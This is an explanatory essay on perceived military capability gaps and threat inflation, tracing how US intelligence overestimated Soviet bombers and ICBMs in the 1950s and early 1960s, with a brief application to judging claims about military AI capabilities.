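# Perceived Capability Gaps and Threat Inflation in Military Technology Competition

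## What is a perceived capability gap, and when does a warning become threat inflation?

In February 1960, American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have between 140 and 200 intercontinental ballistic missiles on launchers by mid-1961, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*. By September 1961, they had cut the number to between 10 and 25, as the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) shows. That was still somewhat high. The R-7, the first Soviet intercontinental ballistic missile, had six launch facilities in total, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *R-7*. Four were at Plesetsk in northern Russia, according to NTI's *Plesetsk Cosmodrome*, and the other two were at the test range.

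An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a land-based missile that can reach the other superpower's territory. The forecasts appeared in National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), each of which gave the US intelligence agencies' agreed judgment on one question. A board under the Director of Central Intelligence drafted each NIE from material that all the agencies submitted, and an agency that disagreed could record its dissent in a footnote. On ICBMs, the Air Force often dissented in favor of higher estimates and the Army in favor of lower ones, as the CIA's Howard Stoertz noted in a 1968 paper included in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970).

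A perceived capability gap is a belief that a rival is ahead, or soon will be, in some military capability, whether or not it is. The Americans who expected those missiles held such a belief. Some perceived gaps are real, and most of the famous ones were forecasts. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* describes a comparison between the ICBM force that the United States had planned and the force that analysts thought the Soviet Union would build. Washington knew its own plan, but the Soviet figure was a guess, and for most of the period it was a guess about what Soviet industry *could* deploy. Greg Thielmann's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, published by the Arms Control Association, calls this an "apples and oranges" comparison. Comparing the most a rival could build with what one's own country has budgeted for will usually make the rival look alarming.

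### What it means to "have" a weapon

Much of the confusion about gaps comes from wording that blurs how far along a weapon is. A technology exists once somebody has made it work. A weapon is in testing while engineers fire it to learn its range and how often it fails. A government is buying it once a factory is producing it on a schedule. A fielded capability is one that trained units have and can use, not one that has only been announced, tested or bought.

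The adoption lag is the time between a technology becoming available and becoming a fielded capability. The Soviet R-7 missile shows how long this can be. Engineers launched it successfully in August 1957. A government commission declared the first pad at Plesetsk operational in December 1959, according to RussianSpaceWeb, and two more pads entered service in July 1961, nearly four years after the first successful flight. Even after deployment, crews at Plesetsk needed seven or eight hours to prepare a launch, and crews at the test range needed between 12 and 16.

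American analysts understood the distinction. In the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*, a National Intelligence Estimate of August 1960, the Navy's intelligence chief wrote that an initial operational capability required a few missiles from series production, say ten, that the Soviets could have placed with trained units at existing launch sites. The agencies mostly counted launchers, since a working launcher implies guidance equipment, fuel storage, test gear and crew housing.

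Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA office that drafted the estimates, explained in a February 1961 note for briefings to Congress that the analysts had better evidence about the testing of Soviet missiles than about their deployment. Their evidence on development, testing and performance was fairly solid because the United States monitored firings from the Soviet test range. The evidence on production and deployment was so "fragmentary and equivocal" that they would have preferred to give no numbers, but they gave them because they thought the threat too important to pass over. Six months earlier, the agencies had reported that they could identify no training of missile troops and no operational launch site apart from the test range. Most of them nonetheless kept to their view, inferred from the tests, that the Soviets had fielded about ten missiles by 1 January 1960.

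The same four meanings of "have" apply to military AI. The term loosely covers software that picks out targets and sorts intelligence, autonomous drones, tools that help staffs plan operations, and software for attacking or defending computer networks. A program that spots vehicles in satellite images may exist in a laboratory, do well in an exercise and win a contract before any headquarters has trained with it. An outsider who reads about the contract therefore learns little about whether a headquarters can use the program. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, points out that software may also be harder to verify than older kinds of weapon.

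### When a warning goes too far

The usual definition of threat inflation is an attempt by elites to create concern that goes "beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". It comes from *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, Thrall and Cramer's (2009) edited volume on American policy after the attacks of September 2001. Thrall and Cramer offer the definition as a baseline and concede that many scholars, including some of the volume's contributors, find it imperfect.

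The hardest part of this definition to apply is the word "disinterested". To call a warning inflated, one has to know what an analyst with no stake in the answer would have concluded from the evidence available at the time, not from what the archives later revealed. A forecast can therefore be wrong without being inflated. The scientists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb feared a German one, although Germany decided in June 1942 against a crash programme. The *Bulletin* article calls their fear mistaken but says they were right to press ahead in 1942, given how little they could know.

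Realist scholars, who explain foreign policy by states' need for security in a world with no authority above them, take this point much further. Thrall and Cramer summarise their view as holding that most apparent inflation is disagreement about worst cases under uncertainty, and that people usually cannot tell at the time which estimates lie outside the plausible range. The concept of threat inflation would be useless if that were always true.

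Records sometimes show how different people interpreted the same evidence. In February 1960 an interagency group of mostly military officers, chaired by an Army major, began looking for Soviet missile sites. In April it concluded that the test range at Tyuratam was the only operational one, which contradicted the standing National Intelligence Estimate. According to a Department of Defense history, the chairman briefed the Director of Central Intelligence, Allen Dulles, on the finding. In August the Army's intelligence chief complained in a footnote that his colleagues were setting aside negative evidence and overestimating as a result. A lower estimate was therefore available in 1960 to people with access to the classified evidence.

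Those people may not have been disinterested. The Army competed with the Air Force for money, and a small Soviet missile force supported its case about as well as a large one supported the Air Force's. The low estimates were also wrong. The lowest forecast in the August 1960 estimate, which the Army and Navy favoured, was 200 launchers by mid-1963; a year later the agencies, with much better evidence, expected 75 to 125. None of the participants is therefore a reliable standard for judging the others, but a later reader can still check whether the number followed from the evidence, whether the doubts were reported with it, and whether and how it changed when new evidence came in.

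The NIE drafters do reasonably well by that test. They admitted how little they knew, and they cut the estimate sharply in 1961. Their weakest step was not counting it as evidence against deployment when a good deal of searching found no sign of it. The CIA later called the estimates "reasonable, although erroneous", which may be about right, though the agency was judging its own work.

### Error, caution and exaggeration

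An estimate can be too high for different reasons. The simplest is honest error, in which an analyst gives a best guess, states its uncertainty, and is wrong.

A worst-case estimate describes the most a rival could do, rather than what it will probably do, and there is nothing improper about making one. In a footnote in August 1960, the Army's intelligence chief gave both a probable estimate and a worst-case assumption. He believed that on 1 January the Soviets had only an emergency ability to fire a few ICBMs, probably from research facilities, but he added that it was prudent for planning purposes to assume a proper operational capability. The two statements are consistent, but when a speech or headline repeats only the planning assumption, it reads as a finding. Members of Congress had been arguing over intelligence figures for some time when Thomas Gates, the Secretary of Defense, told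 them in January 1960 that those figures had dealt with theoretical Soviet capability and that he was now presenting a probable one for the first time.

In the Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions*, Benjamin Friedman defines threat inflation as speech that gives an exaggerated sense of danger, so a warning can qualify even when every word is true. His main example is a speaker who mentions a possible danger without saying how likely it is. Someone who warns a beginner on a gentle New Hampshire ski slope about avalanches, using stories from the Canadian Rockies, exaggerates the danger without lying.

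Officials sometimes exaggerate threats deliberately. In 1948 General Lucius Clay, the American commander in Berlin, sent a cable warning that war could come with "dramatic suddenness". According to the Cato Institute, he admitted years later that his superiors had asked him for it, and nothing in Moscow's posture pointed to such a war. Rivals also exaggerate their own strength. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of missiles he did not have, and told his son that what mattered was that Americans believed in Soviet power. An analyst who believes such a boast has made an honest mistake.

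Writers disagree over whether to reserve the term "threat inflation" for dishonest cases. Rosenberg (2025), in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, reserves it for knowing exaggeration and uses "threat emphasis" when a politician sincerely thinks the danger enormous and plays on fear to make others see it. The distinction is morally important but hard to apply because, as Rosenberg acknowledges, it can depend on knowing the speaker's intentions. Historians rarely have a confession like Clay's, but they quite often have the evidence that was available to the speaker, which is a good reason to judge the warning against that evidence and treat sincerity as a separate question. On this reading, threat inflation is creating more concern about a threat than a disinterested reading of the evidence would justify. An analyst who reports a mistaken best guess along with its doubts has not inflated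 the threat, but a senator who repeats the guess without the doubts has, even if he believes what he says.

### The two errors and what they cost

A state assessing a rival can perceive a lead that does not exist or miss a real one. Both errors occurred during the Cold War, when the estimators who forecast too many Soviet missiles around 1960 later forecast too few. In *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, CIA historians write that estimators failed to recognise in the National Intelligence Estimates of the 1960s what the Soviet leadership would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile deployments.

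At first sight, one error seems much worse than the other. Missing a real lead can mean defeat or a war that earlier preparation would have prevented, and Europe's slow response to Hitler is the usual example. Seeing a false lead mostly wastes money. This difference is why cautious people arm on thin evidence. Suppose a needless buildup does harm W, failing to answer a real lead does harm M, and the probability that the lead is real is p. Arming is the better bet when pM is greater than (1 − p)W, or when p is greater than W/(W + M). If missing a real lead would be nine times as bad as a needless buildup, the threshold is 10 percent.

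Worst-case planners can reasonably arm against a lead that probably does not exist. But while a 10 percent chance that a rival is ahead may justify a buildup, it does not justify telling the public that the rival is ahead. Officials who need votes for the buildup are tempted to say so anyway.

The calculation also depends on W, the total harm from a needless buildup, which people tend to set too low. A buildup may frighten the rival into one of its own and bring a dangerous weapon into the world sooner. The *Bulletin* article argues that the American rush for ICBMs helped create the present situation, in which a president has only minutes to decide how to answer a warning of attack. If W is three times what the planners assumed, the threshold in the example rises from 10 percent to 25 percent.

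The people who judge a threat don't face the same consequences for a mistake as the country does. Rosenberg notes that appearing to underestimate a threat can hurt a politician far more than overestimating it, and the Cato Institute makes a similar point about officials, who can protect themselves from blame by warning loudly. Overestimating a threat can sometimes hurt a politician too. In 2012 Barack Obama mocked Mitt Romney for calling Russia the biggest geopolitical threat to the United States, and the remark hurt Romney politically, though largely because he seemed to be underrating terrorism. Stigler (2016) observes in *The Danger of False Peril* that a state that avoids overreacting has only a "quiet success", which gives historians little to write about. That makes it hard to learn from experience how often caution was excessive.

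### Suboptimal arming

Whether a belief about a rival was true is a separate question from whether arming was a sensible response. The political scientist Charles Glaser supplies the standard terms for the second question. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* (2004), he asks whether a buildup is the best available way for a state to protect its security and other vital interests. If it is, the state should arm, even at the risk of provoking a war. Suboptimal arming is a buildup that is poorly matched to the state's security environment and leaves the state less secure than some alternative would have.

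That environment includes much more than the rival's weapons. Glaser (GW Research, 2011) lists the state's own motives, its power, how easy it is to attack or defend, and what it knows about the rival's motives. Distance and water help a defender. Nuclear weapons do too, because a state that can retaliate can deter a richer and stronger one. So a state may know it is behind in some weapon and still have no good reason to catch up.

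Glaser names three races that he thinks reflected flawed policy: Germany's naval challenge to Britain in the early twentieth century, Japan's to the United States from the 1930s, and the American decision to build missiles with multiple warheads from the 1970s. In his short account, he faults the states for passing up better options, not for miscounting the other side's forces. His 2004 article found nearly every case it examined suboptimal, a result that Thomas Pankratz calls surprising in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, his review for the Austrian defence ministry (BMLV). Pankratz finds the argument coherent but doubts how far it extends, because the cases assume great powers of roughly equal standing and offer no guidance for small or medium-sized states.

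A false gap can therefore lead to a defensible buildup, and a real gap can lead to a bad one. The American bomb project was a response to a German programme that barely existed, but it was defensible given what its advocates knew. Many of the harder cases depend on whether the government could have known better, and how difficult that would have been.

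## How did the United States come to believe in a bomber gap?

In 1953 an American military attaché saw an unfamiliar bomber, the Myasishchev M-4, at Ramenskoye airfield, south of Moscow. NATO called it the Bison. According to the CIA (1992) history of the U-2 spy plane, it looked like the Soviet equivalent of the B-52, the American jet bomber that was only then going into production. American experts had not expected Soviet engineers to design such an aircraft on their own. They had underestimated Soviet engineers before. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, nearly three years earlier than they had predicted.

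The Bison was alarming because it might be able to reach the United States. In a study at about this time, the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, warned that a surprise attack could destroy 85 percent of Strategic Air Command's bombers, which carried the American nuclear threat. Nobody in Washington could check how many Bisons there were. In August 1953, a CIA official told a panel of Air Force advisers that the best pictures of the Soviet interior were ones the German air force had taken during the Second World War, and those covered nothing east of the Urals.

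By 1956 many Americans believed in a bomber gap, meaning that the Soviet Union already led in long-range bombers or soon would. Senator Stuart Symington, a former Secretary of the Air Force, held three months of hearings that year. The hearings concluded that the Soviets already had more bombers of the B-52's class than the United States did, as Michael Krepon recounts in Arms Control Wonk's *The Bomber Gap* (2012). General Curtis LeMay told the senators that the Soviet Union would be stronger than the United States from 1958 on, and might then feel that it should attack.

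### From ten aircraft to eight hundred

The intelligence agencies started with a modest forecast. In June 1954, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities and Main Lines of Policy Through Mid-1959* projected that the Soviets would have about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959. The agencies assumed that the Soviets would advance in an orderly way from the Tu-4, a copy of the American B-29, to something like the B-52, and would reach mass production around the end of the decade. The CIA's own account of the episode, *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, gives both the figure and the reasoning.

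An air display in Moscow in 1955 changed this picture. The Soviets flew what seem to have been the same ten Bisons around the reviewing stand in different formations, and observers thought they had seen at least 20. Because some aircraft are always under repair, analysts assumed that more were in service than had flown. Allowing for normal operating practice and the expected serviceability rate, they concluded that the Soviets might have as many as 40, in effect assuming that half the fleet could fly.

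The serviceability allowance was sensible for an ordinary day. It failed here because the ten aircraft were apparently every Bison in existence, and the Soviets had made a special effort to fly them all. Double counting and the allowance each doubled the number, so 10 aircraft became an estimate of 40.

The details of the display are less certain than its fame would suggest. CIA historians assign it to Aviation Day on one page and to May Day on the next. Arms Control Wonk has ten Bisons and Bears passing the stand six times, and analysts counting 60. (The Bear was the Tu-95, a heavy bomber with turboprop engines, which the Soviets first showed at the Tushino air show in July 1955.)

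The far larger jump came in the agencies' forecasts. In March 1956, the CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US and Key Overseas Installations* (1956) estimated that the Soviets had about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears in operational units at the start of the year, and forecast 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959. In January 1957, the agencies forecast 500 Bisons and 300 Bears for mid-1960, a total of 800.

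The Soviets built fewer than 100 Bisons in total and kept about 100 Bears in service. The estimate drawn from the display was therefore about 30 aircraft too high, and the forecast for mid-1959 was at least 500 too high. Within a year of the display, the Soviets did have the 20 Bisons that they had seemed to have in 1955, as competent observers saw 22 Bisons and 12 Bears in the air together on 26 April 1956. But production never caught up with the forecast. By the agencies' own figures, Soviet industry had built about 40 Bisons by July 1956 and 65 a year later, or about two a month. It would have needed to average 18 a month to build the 700 that the agencies expected by mid-1959 (some of which would never have reached operational units).

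Most of the error, then, came from the assumed production rate, which had very little direct evidence behind it. In the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Deception* (1957), a review of whether Moscow could be fooling them, the agencies acknowledged that such a forecast had to rest more on "deduction and argument" than on tangible evidence. They added that a mistake about the current number of bombers would only slightly affect the forecast for 1960.

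The agencies reasoned that Soviet leaders would think it essential to be able to strike American nuclear forces, would have to rely mainly on aircraft to do so until the end of the decade, and would therefore put substantial effort into long-range bombers. The weak point was the assumption about aircraft. In March 1956 the agencies did not expect a Soviet ICBM before 1960 or 1961, but the R-7 flew in August 1957. Their underestimate of Soviet missile progress probably helped to produce the overestimate of bombers, since a country that expects a missile soon has less reason to pay for hundreds of aircraft to do the same job.

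The 1955 display misled analysts mainly by changing what they believed about Soviet intentions; the 10 or 30 imaginary aircraft mattered much less. Analysts had pictured a gradual programme before the display, but afterwards they thought they were looking at a crash effort. CIA historians blame the display for setting off the run of overestimates, and the jump in the estimate for the same date, from about 100 jet bombers to 400, fits that account.

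The March 1956 estimate gave a figure of 700 Soviet bombers, but it acknowledged that there was too little intelligence to estimate the planned size of the force with satisfactory confidence. It also warned that Moscow might decide to concentrate on missiles instead, which is roughly what it did.

### How the numbers came down

The table shows how many heavy bombers the agencies forecast the Soviet Union would have in service by the middle of each year, along with the document number of each NIE or special estimate (SNIE). The 1954 figure covers only jets. The forecasts of November 1957 and December 1958 include tankers, which refuel other aircraft in flight.

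| Estimate | Mid-1958 | Mid-1959 | Mid-1960 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 1954 (NIE 11-5-54) | – | about 100 | – |
| March 1956 (NIE 11-56) | – | 700 | – |
| January 1957 (SNIE 11-6-57) | – | – | 800 |
| November 1957 (NIE 11-4-57) | 150–250 | 250–450 | 400–600 |
| December 1958 (NIE 11-4-58) | 100–125 | 100–150 | 100–200 |
| Most the Soviets can have had, given what they built | about 200 | about 200 | about 200 |

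Analysts had the least evidence when they made the June 1954 forecast, but it was more accurate than any forecast made in the next four years.

The U-2, which flew above the reach of Soviet fighters, made its first five flights over the Soviet Union between 4 and 10 July 1956. It photographed nine long-range bomber bases, and no Bison bombers appeared at any of them. At the time, the Air Force was claiming that the Soviets had almost 100 Bisons. The U-2 also photographed the Fili factory in Moscow, which built the Bison, and the airfield at Ramenskoye, where the Soviets tested it. Allen Dulles, the Director of Central Intelligence, later called the pictures of the bases "million-dollar" photography.

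The U-2 flights cannot have started the belief in a bomber gap, because the agencies had forecast 700 heavy bombers in March 1956, four months before the first flight over Soviet territory. Popular accounts sometimes claim that one of the July flights photographed about 30 Bisons on a single airfield, and that analysts multiplied this figure by the number of Soviet bomber bases, not realising that they had seen the whole fleet. The absence of Bisons at the nine bases also counts against this story. Even if a U-2 did photograph a row of them at another airfield, the production figures that the CIA drew from the photographs and began to circulate in November 1956 were lower than the earlier ones.

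But the photographs took longer to settle the matter than the CIA history of the U-2 suggests. The history says that the photo interpreters were able to put "finis" to the controversy when they completed their work at the end of August 1956, yet the forecast of 800 dates from January 1957. Pictures of empty bases showed that the Soviets had few Bisons in the summer of 1956, but they could still have had hundreds by 1960. Analysts could lower the forecast only after seeing, over time, that the factories were not speeding up production.

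In May 1957, the CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957) put current strength at 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears. The previous August, the agencies had predicted about 90 Bisons and 130 Bears by mid-1957. The board that drafted the estimates agreed that this shortfall called into question the forecast of 800 bombers (500 Bisons and 300 Bears), but it did not want to issue a correction yet. It hoped for better production evidence within months, disliked revising one part of a military forecast alone, and knew that the subject was contentious. It proposed to settle the question in that year's main estimate. Twelve days later, the agencies cited the forecast of 500 Bisons and 300 Bears again in their review of Soviet deception.

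The main estimate, the CIA's *Main Trends in Soviet Capabilities and Policies 1957-1962* (1957), appeared in November. The agencies reported "unusually good evidence" about the one factory known to make Bisons, which pointed to 65 built by mid-1957, with about 50 available to operational units. Thinner evidence on the Bear suggested about 40 in units. These add up to 90, the bottom of the agencies' range of 90 to 150 for that year. The top of the range depended on some signs that there might be 90 Bisons and 60 Bears. Building 90 Bisons would have required a second factory in the programme, and the agencies had almost no evidence of one.

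They thought technical trouble might explain the low output, but that Soviet planners had more likely chosen a modest programme because heavy bombers were expensive and better weapons were on the way. This was a good explanation, but it fitted badly with the forecast a page later of 400 to 600 aircraft by 1960. Intelligence officers from the Army and the Joint Staff pointed out the inconsistency in a dissent. They wrote that the expected bomber programme had "failed to develop", and that even the low figures in the forecast required an increase in production that nobody had yet seen. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented in the other direction. He thought that the forecast should count bombers alone, and that the Soviets would have another 300 to 500 tankers by mid-1961.

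Both dissents served the budget interests of the services that made them, as did the later dissents on missiles. In this case, though, the Army and the Joint Staff made the better argument from evidence that all the participants shared. In the CIA's *Validity Study and Post Mortem on NIE 11-4-57* (1958), the agencies reviewed their own record and named heavy bombers as the "chief bone of contention". They conceded that in 1956 they had projected too fast a buildup and somewhat overrated the performance of certain Soviet long-range bombers.

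U.S. intelligence agencies made the decisive cut to their forecast of Soviet heavy bombers in December 1958, in the CIA's *Main Trends in Soviet Capabilities and Policies, 1958-1963* (1958). *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, written by the president's son, compared it with the previous year's estimate for the White House. The agencies now believed that the Soviets had probably decided within the last year or so not to build up rapidly with their present heavy bombers, but still expected the force to grow to between 200 and 300 by 1962.

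### Why Congress distrusted the lower figures

When the CIA began to give out its reduced Bison figures in November 1956, it did not say where they came from. Some members of Congress, who knew nothing of the U-2, suspected politics and suggested that either someone had inflated the old estimates to win the Air Force more money or the White House had ordered lower ones to hold spending down. Officials at the White House, the CIA and the Air Force could not answer them by describing the U-2's photographs.

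The secrecy had a diplomatic cause. The Soviets had detected the flights and protested on 10 July, and President Eisenhower halted the flights that evening. He ordered that nobody mention the project outside the executive branch. Soviet protests aside, he told Dulles, he feared losing Americans' confidence if they learned their government had been violating another country's airspace. The White House could use the photographs privately, for instance to turn down Air Force requests for more B-52s, but not to persuade anyone in public.

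Secrecy also slowed the correction inside the CIA. Its security office tied clearances to particular posts, kept the pictures in a locked room and thought the information too sensitive for the agency's own publications. As a result, many of the analysts who worked on estimates never saw the best evidence. The agency was still working on its memorandum *Downward Revision of Estimates on Soviet BISON Strength* (1957) in March of the next year, and it sent a copy to its legislative counsel, who dealt with Congress.

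### Was the display a trick?

Krepon treats the 1955 flypast as a classic bogus display that had its intended effect. CIA historians are more guarded, writing that the analytical crisis was "subsequently attributed" to a Soviet deception. They cite a Western scholar, Lawrence Freedman, for the claim that the display involved a special effort, and they cite no Soviet order. Flying the same aircraft past again would certainly mislead a foreign attaché, but it would also make the display look larger to a Moscow crowd, which may have been all the organisers wanted.

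In their 1957 review, American analysts thought Soviet deception unlikely. They reasoned that a government trying to exaggerate its bomber force would have used other easily available methods, and would have hidden or altered the evidence that had recently led the analysts to lower their figures. They were less sure about their forecast, because it depended so heavily on their general ideas about Soviet behaviour. They wrote that they could not rule out self-deception in the forecast, perhaps with some Soviet encouragement.

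### What the Soviet Union built instead

The Soviets apparently never found the Bison satisfactory. By the end of the 1960s they had withdrawn about half of the Bisons from bomber service, and they converted many to tankers. The Bear became the mainstay of the heavy bomber force and stayed in service throughout the Cold War.

Soviet factories were meanwhile building a medium jet bomber, the Tu-16 Badger, faster than the agencies had expected. In March 1956 the agencies forecast 700 Badgers in long-range units by mid-1959, but by mid-1957 they thought there were already about 850. They had therefore overestimated one kind of Soviet bomber and underestimated another in the same March 1956 forecast. The Badger was suited to war in Europe and Asia, and could barely reach North America on a one-way mission.

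The Soviet leadership had settled on ICBMs for striking the United States by the late 1950s at the latest. Khrushchev had been saying publicly, both in the Soviet press and to foreigners, that missiles were making bombers less important. In November 1957 American analysts thought he might be preparing his own people for a smaller bomber force and might also be trying to make the American bomber force look obsolete.

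## How did the missile gap arise, and what disproved it?

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet government announced that it had successfully tested an ICBM, the R-7. American analysts had good reason to believe it, since a U-2 had photographed the new test range at Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan, three weeks earlier. In October the same type of rocket put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit.

The Soviet Union was thus ahead in testing, but according to the Arms Control Association, it never had more deployed ICBMs than the United States during the years of the supposed gap. The association reports that the first American ICBM, the Atlas D, became operational in September 1959, a few months before the first Soviet one. Americans who believed in the gap assumed that the country that tested first would also field missiles first, and in large numbers.

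In November 1957 the intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year sooner with a crash programme. The United States was planning to have 65 Atlas missiles by 1961. In a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection of histories and documents, the journalist Fred Kaplan argues that the figure of 500 began as an estimate of bombers. By his account, Air Force intelligence had calculated that the Soviets would need about 500 bombers to hit their assumed American targets, and when the bombers failed to appear, it applied the same number to missiles.

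Kaplan is probably right that the assumption about Soviet aims persisted after the evidence for it was gone. But the missile gap replaced the bomber gap less neatly than he suggests. The agencies kept forecasting a large bomber force until December 1958, so for about a year they expected the Soviets to build both large bomber and missile forces.

A second alarm came from the Gaither report, which a panel of private citizens gave Eisenhower in November 1957. He had asked for a second opinion on how to get earlier warning of a Soviet attack and protect civilians from one. The panel also examined the vulnerability of Strategic Air Command's (SAC's) bases. The report was secret, but the press was soon discussing it, and Senator Symington campaigned for its release. Kaplan notes that the panel could not have known how little evidence supported the missile forecasts.

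### Too few tests

Evidence against the forecast began to build up in 1958. The CIA's scientists tracked Soviet test flights by radar and intercepted the missiles' radio signals, which allowed them to estimate a missile's size, weight and accuracy. By August 1958 they had counted six ICBM tests, and the Soviets had fired none for some time.

Symington heard a different story from Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the Atlas. Lanphier's sources in Air Force intelligence believed that the Soviets were testing far more often and that CIA staff were keeping this from Allen Dulles. Dulles had an interagency committee investigate, and it found nothing to support the story. The committee guessed that Lanphier's sources had been counting tests of shorter-range missiles.

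But Lanphier had also noticed that six tests were too few to be consistent with a forecast of 100 Soviet ICBMs by 1959 or 1960. In Convair's experience, a missile needed at least 20 test flights before it was ready for service, and building the launch sites took even longer. Lanphier thought the count of tests must be wrong. Over the next several months, Dulles and his staff reluctantly came to believe that the forecast was wrong, but they had no replacement for it.

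Eisenhower was harder to alarm. When the charge of a missile gap began to circulate in 1958, he had his staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, find out what had become of the bomber gap. Goodpaster reported that the earlier claim had rested on guesses about Soviet production.

Nikita Khrushchev tried to make the low test count look unimportant. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". This was one of many boasts, but it influenced two of the CIA's leading missile analysts, who accepted in June that mass production had begun. At joint Senate hearings on missiles and space that year, Secretary of Defense Neil McElroy testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States.

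In August 1959 Dulles put the problem to a panel of engineers and officers that included Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft. The previous November the panel had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet tests by July, but the Soviets had made 15. The panel concluded that the programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace, whereas the agencies had earlier suspected a crash effort. It also concluded that the Soviets would deploy at most 400 to 500 missiles, possibly by late 1962, an estimate that had changed much less than the description of the programme.

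### From "could" to "probably would"

The agencies approved a new estimate in February 1960, after Thomas Gates, McElroy's successor, had described it to Congress. They now estimated what the Soviets would probably deploy instead of what they could deploy. They also began to count missiles on launchers and to treat the total stock as secondary. For mid-1961 they expected 140 to 200 missiles on launchers out of a stock of 175 to 270, so counting only those on launchers was enough to lower the headline figure.

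The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* estimated that in mid-1961 the Soviets would need 400 to 500 ICBMs on launchers to be very sure of severely damaging SAC's bases and the unprotected American missile sites. Only a crash programme could have produced that many, and there was no sign of one. Even with such a force, the Soviets would have faced retaliation from bombers already in the air and from ships and submarines at sea. The analysts therefore judged that Soviet leaders would not pay for so large a force, and would settle for a smaller one that could deter the Americans from attacking or blunt an attack that seemed imminent.

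This was a better question than the old one, but nobody had new evidence of deployment to answer it. The agencies based the "probable" figure on what they inferred Soviet planners wanted, working back from a list of American targets, and warned that the calculation was especially sensitive to their assumptions. The Air Force's intelligence chief changed one assumption. He thought Moscow wanted "decisive military superiority", so he forecast 640 launchers for mid-1963, while his colleagues forecast 350 to 450.

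The change looked like a trick to Democrats in Congress. A year earlier the administration had warned of a three-to-one Soviet lead, and now, in an election year, Gates denied that there was a gap. Senate Majority Leader Lyndon Johnson opened a closed hearing on 29 January by saying that he wanted to know why the administration had changed the "yardstick". Dulles answered that the lower figures came not only from a new yardstick but also from what the CIA was learning about Soviet decisions from the tests. He said that 15 of the 21 successful long-range Soviet ICBM firings had taken place in 1959.

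In June 1961 Roger Hilsman, the State Department's intelligence chief, asked in a footnote that the agencies state both the largest ICBM force the Soviets could have and the force they probably had. With both numbers, readers could not easily mistake a worst case for a forecast.

### The agencies divide

Dulles left the hearing angry and ordered a full review. His staff reported that they had identified no ICBM launch sites in the field, and that the CIA had the equivalent of only 10 to 12 analysts working full-time on finding one. The Air Force eventually gave its closely held list of suspected sites to the interagency group, which was led by an Army major. The group examined about 95 places and confirmed one, the test range at Tyuratam. It rated none as probable and four as possible, including Plesetsk. A successor group reviewed the suspected sites again that summer and autumn, at about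 six a day, according to NSA's *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, a memoir by one of its members.

The CIA's analysts could explain some of this absence, since U-2s had not covered much of the country and might have missed a few sites. But the analysts had also asked American contractors what it took to build missile bases, and concluded that a force of 500 would require as many as 500,000 construction workers, an effort so large that somebody should have noticed it.

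In August 1960 the agencies stopped trying to agree on a single figure. The State Department's text of the estimate sets out three possible Soviet missile programmes. Dulles chose one, the Air Force chose another, and the Army and Navy chose the smallest. State and the Joint Staff took positions between those of Dulles and the Air Force. The participants added 36 dissenting footnotes.

The table shows how many ICBM launchers each agency expected the Soviets to have. CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) gives the forecasts for mid-1961 made in August 1960. For February 1960 and September 1961, the CIA columns show the agencies' majority view. The last row is from a later CIA count that excludes launchers at the test range.

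| Estimate | CIA, mid-1961 | Army and Navy, mid-1961 | Air Force, mid-1961 | CIA, mid-1963 | Army and Navy, mid-1963 | Air Force, mid-1963 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | about 140 | 185 | 350–450 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 50 | 200 | 400 | 200 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | "a few" | at least 120 | 150–300 | 100–200 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | 10–25 | about 50 | 75–125 | 75–125 | about 250 |
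| Actual | 4 | 4 | 4 | 91 | 91 | 91 |

The Army and Navy cut their figure for mid-1961 from 140 to 50 in six months, mainly because they counted the failure to find sites as evidence. (Kaplan's chapter puts their low figures in the February estimate, but they first appear in August.)

The differences mattered because the estimates implied different threats to SAC. The CIA's figures implied that the Soviets would be able to severely damage most of SAC's bases in a first salvo by late 1961, and the Air Force's figures implied that they could do so about six months sooner. The Army and Navy's figures implied that the Soviets could devastate American cities in 1961 but could not disarm SAC. This low forecast was easy to dismiss as self-serving because it came from the Air Force's rivals.

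People outside the agencies often didn't know a low forecast existed. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending its estimates to contractors, so analysts at RAND, which worked for the Air Force, saw only Air Force figures or higher ones. Some of them tested their conclusions against an attack by 150 Soviet missiles and thought they were being cautious. Daniel Ellsberg, who was a RAND analyst during this period, later told The Real News that his Air Force colleagues had called the Army and Navy's low estimates treasonous.

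SAC's intelligence officers went further than the Air Force, giving briefings that claimed the Soviets were hiding ICBMs in barn silos and medieval monasteries. Photographs of empty fields could not disprove this claim.

### What Kennedy was told, and when

Kennedy made the gap one of the main themes of his 1960 campaign. According to Reeves in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*, Kennedy's most powerful line was "We are facing a gap on which we are gambling with our survival." In October he told a television audience that the Soviets would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s.

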